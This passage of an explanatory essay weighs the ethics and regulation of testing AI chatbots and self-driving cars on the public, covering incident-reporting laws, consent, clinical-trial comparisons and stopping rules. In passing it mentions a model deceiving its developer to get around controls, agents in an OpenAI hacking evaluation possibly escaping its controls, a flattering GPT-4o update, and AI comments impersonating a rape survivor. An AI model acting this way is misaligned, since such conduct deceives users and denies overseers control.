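- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
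- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as through a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack.

Developers must report these incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also send reports. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

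New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

California's law exempts individual reports from public-records requests, so the public can't read them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined information. New York's office will also publish annual reports. A summary could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but if it lists only a few anonymous cases, other developers may not learn enough to look for the same fault in their own systems.

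Most of the chatbot failures in earlier sections wouldn't meet these definitions. The GPT-4o update flattered hundreds of millions of people, but nothing on California's list covers that. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify because it did damage outside the company, but nowhere near $1 billion, and nobody was injured. It might still count if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, since the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. The laws are best suited to failures that are already close to a disaster, and they will miss many milder ones that might give an early warning.

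### One beta for 100,000 customers

A hypothetical carmaker wants to send 100,000 customers a new feature that steers the car through city junctions while the driver supervises. The screen will show the word "beta". The table gives the main requirements in China, the European Union and the United States.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | File the update, get a permit if it changes registered parameters, and get each owner's confirmation | Get vehicle approval that covers the feature | Certify that the car still meets federal standards |
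| During | Report accidents within 24 or 48 hours and mileage every quarter | Report serious crashes promptly and performance regularly | Report certain serious crashes within five days of learning of them |
| After a defect appears | Recall the cars and stop making and selling defective ones | Correct or recall the cars, or risk losing approval | Tell NHTSA within five working days of identifying the defect, then notify owners and fix the cars |

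In Europe, approval would normally come under a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, which Gasgoo says is less strict than China's new standard in areas such as driver monitoring. A carmaker still needs approval even if 100,000 customers agree to use an unfinished product. It can test prototypes under national rules, but those are the company's own vehicles.

Suppose each customer uses the feature for ten miles a day, for a daily total of a million miles. If a fault sets off an airbag once every two million miles, such a crash will happen about every two days. China's regulators should learn of the first one by about the time the second happens. NHTSA might not learn of it until two or three more have happened. In both countries the company first has to find out about the crash, and a report doesn't stop anyone from using the feature.

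Rare failures would take much longer to measure. In six months, the limit for a test under Article 60 without an extension, these cars would cover about 180 million miles, too few to show that the feature causes no more deaths than human drivers, even if nobody dies. Over the 24 months that China normally allows for in-depth testing, they would cover 730 million miles, enough for a rough estimate of the death rate. But if the feature were only as safe as the average American driver, about eight people would die during that test.

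## Can the public serve as test subjects?

Some of those eight people would probably be pedestrians or people in other cars, who never agreed to take part in a test. A regulator's approval makes the test legal, but it doesn't settle whether the company learns from public use what it would from a proper test, or whether it is justified in exposing people to the risk. Even an excellent test can be unfair, and people's free consent doesn't make a badly designed one informative.

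### How a public beta compares with a clinical trial

Drug trials also expose people to possible harm to learn something. Before a typical large trial starts, researchers write down what effect they expect and how they will measure it. They also register the trial, so that others will notice if they never publish. They then give the new drug to a random group of patients and an existing treatment or a placebo to the rest. An independent committee watches the results and can recommend stopping early if the drug is hurting people or works so well that withholding it would be wrong.

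| | Clinical trial | The best rollouts | The weakest rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Written down before the trial | OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's bad behaviour before looking at the results | The company waits to see what users find |
| Control group | Random assignment | A canary runs beside the old version | Everyone gets the new version, or careful volunteers get it first |
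| Outcome measure | Chosen in advance and tied to patients' health | Failed requests, or crashes with injuries | Thumbs-up ratings, or different kinds of crash for the product and its rivals |
| Stopping rule | An independent committee reviews the results | Software halts a bad release within minutes | Managers decide after a public outcry |
| Publication | Registered and expected | Waymo publishes its mileage | The company withholds crash details |

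Google's canaries have most of these features, but they detect only failures that a computer can count. A control group also doesn't help much if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update compared two versions properly, but it measured how much people liked and used them.

Carmakers could come much closer to a clinical trial than they usually do. Suppose 200,000 customers ask for a new driver-assistance feature and the company switches it on for a random half of them. If each customer drives 10,000 miles in the next year, each group would cover a billion miles. Assuming a hypothetical rate of one airbag crash per million miles, the group without the feature would have about 1,000 crashes. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 45 crashes between the groups, so a true difference of 15 percent, or about 150 crashes, would be hard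 to miss.

The company should count every crash in both groups, including those that happen while the feature is off. Otherwise, the feature could look safer than it is because drivers switch it off in bad weather, which is one of the problems with Tesla's figures. The drawback is that half the customers would have to wait a year for something they want.

Engineers and sociologists described new technology as an experiment long before AI companies spoke of iterative deployment. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger did so in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. In *Society as a laboratory*, Krohn and Weyer (1994) argue that when nobody can reproduce real conditions in a laboratory, putting a technology into use becomes a way of finishing the research. They explain that society lets scientists make mistakes freely because a failed laboratory experiment has little effect on anyone outside,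 but this reason does not apply to a test on the public.

Before calling a risky novelty an experiment, Krohn and Weyer look for a hypothesis, a situation arranged to test it (with someone observing the effects), and an organised research process with links to scientific institutions. Without organised research, they prefer the term "hazardous evolutionary changes". If a beta's maker can't say how often people use the product or how often it fails, that term describes the beta better than "test" does.

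Kroes (2016) is more sceptical. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, he argues that introducing a technology into society isn't an experiment in the sense used in the natural and social sciences. An experimenter is supposed to intervene in a system and control it, and Kroes thinks this idea becomes problematic when the system includes a whole society. Microsoft could set Bing's turn limit, for instance, but it couldn't control what a newspaper columnist would ask the chatbot or how millions of readers would behave after reading his article.

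This objection has little force against a one-hour canary, because the company controls which version handles each request. It is much stronger against a claim to have tested how chatbots affect loneliness over a year, because the product, its users and the news about it have all changed during that time.

### The argument for exposing people

A company that wants to justify a public test needs three premises:

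1. Some failures appear only in real use.
2. Finding them early prevents greater harm later.
3. The people exposed to the risk have consented, or the company treats them fairly.

The first two claims, if true, show that a public test can do good. They don't show that the company may impose the test's risks on a particular person, so the argument also needs the third.

### Failures that appear only in real use

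In 1975 someone checking for leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A large official study of reactor safety, published the year before, had left out the possibility that burning cable insulation might start a major accident. According to Krohn and Weyer, later simulation tests that included the danger of candles revealed unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors.

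Real use clearly revealed something that the experts had missed. But once they knew about candles, they could find the same weakness elsewhere without another power plant fire. A problem that appears "only in real use" is often one that nobody had thought to test for, as with Bing's long conversations. This still supports some real use, since a company can't plan a test for a danger that nobody has imagined. It doesn't show that the company needs a very large number of users, or that it should keep exposing them after it has learned what to test.

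A company can also learn from real use without exposing the public, as OpenAI did with its staff trials and replayed conversations. These methods are weakest when a failure depends on how people respond over time or affect one another. A laboratory can't easily reproduce a year of growing reliance on a chatbot, or an evening when hundreds of robotaxis need help at once.

The philosopher David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes such effects hard to manage. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so many people may depend on it that changing it is difficult. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) proposes avoiding this dilemma by introducing the technology gradually, watching its effects and using them to improve it.

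This is close to OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment, but the dilemma is also a reason not to grow fast. A chatbot with a million users is fairly easy to change or withdraw. If it gains 800 million before anyone has measured how it affects them, it becomes hard to change while the company still lacks the information it needed.

### Whether early release saves lives

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, is the best-known calculation in favour of early release. It compares selling self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios examined, and in the short term in most. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a typical comparison.

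| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10 percent safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90 percent safer) | By 2035 | Before launch |
| Cars cover 80 percent of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives for a 20-year delay, an average of 26,000 a year, which is a powerful argument against waiting for perfection.

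It is a weaker argument for skipping a three-month test. If the test delayed every later sale by three months, about 6,500 more people would die, based on the same average. But people take decades to replace their cars in these scenarios, so a company could probably make up for a short initial delay. The number of deaths caused by caution depends on whether it slows adoption years later, and a small, careful launch might even speed up adoption by avoiding a scandal.

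According to RAND's article, imperfect cars improve faster if they are put on the road, because they learn from the extra miles. The model doesn't test this claim. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user chooses how safe the cars are at first, how they improve and how quickly people adopt them. The model then calculates how many lives those choices would save. In the early scenario, most of the lives saved probably come after 2035, when the cars are already nearly perfect and many more people own one. Much of the benefit would therefore come from the head start in sales, regardless of what the cars had learned from the public.

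A company also can't know at launch that its cars are 10 percent safer. By Kalra and Paddock's estimates, proving such a small improvement in the death rate would take more than 11 billion miles of driving. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for judging whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

The immediate stakes are fairly small in either direction. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 1 percent of the miles and were 10 percent safer, they would save about 37 lives a year. If the company had misjudged them and they were 10 percent more dangerous, they would cause about 37 additional deaths. The case for an early launch therefore rests almost entirely on later benefits.

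Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to this exchange. If early cars put today's road users at greater risk to make future travel safer, the people who bear the risk may never benefit. A net total can also hide who is hurt. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a self-driving car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but those 100 pedestrians die so that others can travel more safely.

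This objection applies most strongly to cars that are still worse than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that releasing even such cars might save more lives in the long run if it helped developers improve them quickly. When cars are already safer for every group of road users, nobody has to accept more risk for the sake of future safety. But to know this, a company would need to measure its cars' effect on pedestrians, cyclists and children separately, and each of those measurements takes longer than measuring the total effect.

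Koopman and Widen add that common-cause failures could make a forecast based on ordinary crashes wrong. They also say that Kalra and Groves essentially treat any measurable fall in deaths as a reason to deploy at once. That is a little unfair to Kalra, who said the right time to deploy was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She worried that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths in the long run. One badly handled crash ended Cruise's programme, though Waymo kept expanding.

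RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and said he had no influence on the work. Readers can put their own assumptions into the model, so they don't have to rely on that assurance.

Companies have used much cruder versions of the argument. In May 2016 Joshua Brown, a Tesla enthusiast, died in Florida when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing the road. Tesla announced the crash on 30 June and described Autopilot as in a "public beta phase". When a magazine editor criticised the delay, Elon Musk told him to "do the bloody math" and claimed that Autopilot would have saved about half a million lives a year if everyone in the world had it.

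The maths didn't support him. Tesla said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot. One death in that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate from almost zero to nearly four times the American average. Most of the miles were also on safer main roads, as with Tesla's later figures.

In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe objects that even correct arithmetic about deaths would leave out other things people care about, such as fairness, trust and control. He points out that people know flying is safer than driving and still have good reason to demand an explanation when an aeroplane crashes.

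Early release can therefore prevent greater harm, but only if the product is safe enough to begin with and the company learns from its use before expanding further. Whether the second premise holds depends on the particular rollout, so a company has to support it with evidence each time.

### The volunteer, the customer and the pedestrian

The case for consent is strongest for a volunteer who asks to test unfinished driving software. She has read that the car may do the wrong thing at the worst time, and she can switch the software off. But her consent also depends on how well she is informed. If the company's chief executive shares videos of drivers with their hands off the wheel, she may think the warnings are just a legal formality.

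Brown drove for 37 and a half minutes on Autopilot, and his hands were off the wheel for 37 of them. Stilgoe describes a survey, published by Tesla, in which 98 percent of German drivers knew that Autopilot had limits. But a driver could know that and still not realize that the system might fail to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. Other carmakers were warier of using customers as testers. A Cadillac spokesman said at the time that the company wouldn't "beta test" with its customers.

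The volunteer also can't consent for anyone else. JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), a legal commentary, argued that Tesla's beta was a test of a self-driving car, whatever the company called it. On this view, customers who tested it needed the same official oversight as professional test drivers, to protect the people around them.

The customer who clicks "agree" has a much weaker connection to the test. He wants to send a message or plan a holiday, and he hasn't read the terms that contain the word "experimental". For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 such people. Some saw fewer of their friends' cheerful posts, and others saw fewer of the gloomy ones. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported in 2014 that people's own posts shifted in the same direction, by at most about one word in a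 thousand.

This was a better experiment than most public betas by the standards of a clinical trial, with random groups, a clear measure and published results. Its weakness was consent. The researchers said that users had agreed by accepting Facebook's data policy, but accepting a general policy is not the same as agreeing to a particular experiment. The journal that published the study later added a statement of concern about the lack of an opportunity to opt out.

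For a new product, even a careful reader may not be able to give fully informed consent, because nobody knows all the risks yet. Van de Poel makes this point about experimental technology in general. A company can at least be honest about what it doesn't know, for example by telling users, "We have not tested how this version behaves in conversations that continue for months."

Consent also requires a real chance to leave. Mollen (2023) examines live-in laboratories, where people live in a building that researchers use to study them. Someone who withdraws from the study loses their home, and Mollen argues that this is a penalty and restricts the person's liberty. Leaving a chatbot is much easier, but the user may still lose a year of saved work, or what feels like a friendship. A driver who dislikes a software update may have no alternative but to stop using a feature he has paid for.

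Pedestrians near a test vehicle haven't agreed to take part in the test and may not know that one is happening. They can't switch the car off, and they don't get the benefit of a ride. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes using cars to collect training data on public roads as risking the lives of pedestrians and other drivers to develop the software. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Hepner (2023) want stronger informed consent that alerts unsuspecting people that they are taking part in an experiment.

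A company can warn the public that it is testing a car on the road, but it can't ask everyone the car passes to agree. If the car passes 2,000 people in a day and each has a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only about 14 percent. If everyone had to agree, a single refusal would stop the test, however useful it was. We also don't ask every pedestrian before letting a 17-year-old learn to drive, although learners normally have to follow rules that an elected government has set.

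Martin and Schinzinger suggested consent by proxy for such cases. The company would publish the information a rational person would need, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure would decide on their behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, one member could still block a project that would benefit everyone else. If a majority is enough, he doubts we should still call it informed consent.

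Researchers in at least one online experiment could easily have sought proxy consent from a forum's moderators. Over several months beginning in late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In some comments, they posed as people with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators, who revealed the experiment in April 2025, banned undisclosed AI comments and would have refused permission if asked.

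The researchers said they had to keep the experiment secret to see how persuasive AI could be in realistic conditions. This concern was reasonable, because people who know they are arguing with a machine may respond differently. But the moderators could have agreed on the members' behalf to a less deceptive version, with a general notice in advance and a full explanation afterwards. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the public would learn very little from a study that had deceived the members.

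### van de Poel's sixteen conditions

van de Poel replaces individual consent with a wider set of conditions. He takes four principles from medical ethics, compares three major codes for research on people, and adapts their rules to technologies whose risks are partly unknown.

| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the risks and protect privacy; be able and willing to change or stop; contain the risks; expand deliberately; stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in; don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises |
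| Do good | Have reason to expect a social benefit; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be fair | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

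Waymo meets several of these conditions fairly well, since it expanded city by city and got state permits where it needed them. It does less well on fairness and withdrawal, because a child near a stopped school bus can't opt out of the test. OpenAI's flattering update did badly on deliberate expansion, because it reached all users in two days.

The conditions can conflict. Long-term monitoring of chatbot conversations could reveal growing dependence, but it would also mean keeping very private information. Van de Poel says his list isn't a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override a condition. This flexibility is sensible, but it also makes it easy for a company to interpret the framework in its own favour, so an outside body should judge the exceptions.

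Official approval can justify testing on the public only if officials know what is happening. Cruise had permission to operate throughout San Francisco, but that permission no longer justified continuing to operate once the company had failed to properly tell regulators that its car had dragged a woman.

### Why a product test isn't legally research

The main American rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". They apply to research that participating federal agencies carry out or fund, and some universities apply them more widely. If a company spends its own money to learn which version of its chatbot works best, the test usually escapes on both grounds. It is meant to improve one product, and no federal money is involved. (Separate federal rules cover trials of drugs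 and medical devices, even when a company pays for them.)

Two teams could therefore do almost the same thing to the same people under different rules. A university team that wants to publish a study of flattering chatbots may need approval from an ethics board, while a company can release a flattering chatbot to hundreds of millions of people without that approval. Facebook's study involved both a company and a university. Cornell decided that its board didn't need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researcher had used only the results.

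The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer thinks people could be worse off if companies experimented less. In *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers*, she uses the term "learning activities" for the many ways companies study people, only some of which meet the traditional definition of research with human subjects. As her title suggests, she thinks that failing to study customers also raises ethical problems.

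Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of objecting more to an experiment that compares two policies than to imposing one of them, untested, on everyone. Suppose a chatbot company doesn't know whether to suggest a break after one hour or two. If it chose one hour for everybody, few people would object. If it tried each version on a random half of its users, some people would complain that it was treating them as guinea pigs. But choosing one hour for everybody also exposes users to an untested choice, and the company never finds out whether it was wrong.

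Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this reaction in 16 studies with almost 6,000 participants. In one example, a hospital wanted doctors to follow safety steps and could print the steps on their badges or hang them on the wall. People often accepted either policy but objected to an experiment that compared the two.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) gave a different explanation. In their studies of companies, people disliked an experiment no more than the worst policy in it. On that view, people objected to Facebook's study mostly because it made some users' feeds gloomier, and they would also have objected to making everyone's feed gloomier. Meyer and her colleagues replied with further studies in which many people objected to comparing two policies even though they approved of both. Both reactions probably exist, and which one is stronger may depend on how researchers describe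 the choice.

Meyer's argument is convincing when a company could reasonably give either version to everyone. It then supports a canary release over an immediate full release, because the canary exposes fewer people to the new version and lets the company learn more. It can't justify putting an unsafe car on the road, because the company had no right to give that version to everyone. It also offers little guidance on pedestrians, who aren't customers of either version.

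Surveys suggest that people would want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2018), which found that a self-driving car might be tolerable if it was four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would need to be about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. In Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, which makes them between five and six times as safe by that measure, enough to meet the lower standard but far short of the higher one.

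Such answers don't show whether people would agree to a test. Someone might demand a very safe car for general sale but accept a small trial nearby, especially one with a clear end date. The studies of A/B tests offer only indirect evidence about chatbots, since few of their examples involve a product that could change what someone believes. Researchers would learn more by describing a specific test, with its risks and protections, and asking people whether they would join it or accept it on their street.

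### What people would need in order to take part

People who only supply data and bear the risk have little say in a test. To give them a meaningful role, the company should start by telling them in plain language, before the test begins, what it wants to learn, how much testing the product has already had, which serious failures are possible and when the test will end. The EU's AI Act already requires something similar for certain high-risk systems. For pedestrians, the company could put a clear sign on each test car and announce the test publicly in the area, and a local authority could question the company before deciding on their behalf.

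Users should be able to leave a beta without a penalty. The company should offer them an older, stable version where this is safe, a refund for a feature they no longer want, and a way to take their saved work with them. The pedestrian can't leave her own street, so the company owes her more protection in other ways. For example, a city could keep test cars away from schools at certain times or require a safety driver there.

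A reporting channel is useful only if somebody has to answer the reports. In the 1950s, the German chemical company Boehringer discovered that some weedkillers contained dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product, and found a way to greatly reduce it. In 1957 it warned other manufacturers around the world. According to Krohn and Weyer, the American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. The early complaint about Bing's chatbot may have been forgotten in a similar way. Every serious report should get a number and a reply by a fixed date, and bystanders who aren't customers should be able to report a car. An outside body could check a sample of closed reports to see whether the company had understood them.

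The company should also decide before the launch what would make it stop. Suppose human drivers in a city have one injury crash per million miles. A company could promise to pause its robotaxis if they have six injury crashes within the first two million miles. Cars as safe as human drivers would trigger a pause by chance less than 2 percent of the time, while cars four times as dangerous would trigger one about 81 percent of the time.

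A rule like this is too slow for some failures. The fleet should stop while engineers investigate if even one robotaxi drags a person under it, or if a bad update affects many cars at once. Someone outside the company also needs the power to enforce the rule, because managers are most tempted to explain away a sixth crash when investors are waiting for a launch in the next city.

People hurt during a test should get compensation quickly, without having to prove that a neural network was badly designed. If a fleet drove 100 million miles a year and had 80 injury crashes, payments averaging $100,000 per crash would total $8 million, or 8 cents a mile. A company that couldn't afford this would be relying on injured people to pay for its development. The payments would also give companies a direct reason to slow expansion when crashes became more common. Money is a poor remedy for a death, though,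 and it would be hard to decide what a chatbot's maker owes someone who broke with their family after months of bad advice.

The people who bore the risk should also learn what the test found. Stilgoe complains of a "privatization of learning", in which a company learns from tests on public roads and decides which lessons to share. Companies have some legitimate secrets, but without revealing their code they can publish how much people used each version, how often it failed seriously, how many users withdrew and why the company stopped or continued the test. After Brown's death, federal investigators had enough data to establish that his car hadn't detected the lorry, but not enough to find out why. Investigators also need data that explains such failures, so that they can warn other carmakers whose cameras might fail in the same way.
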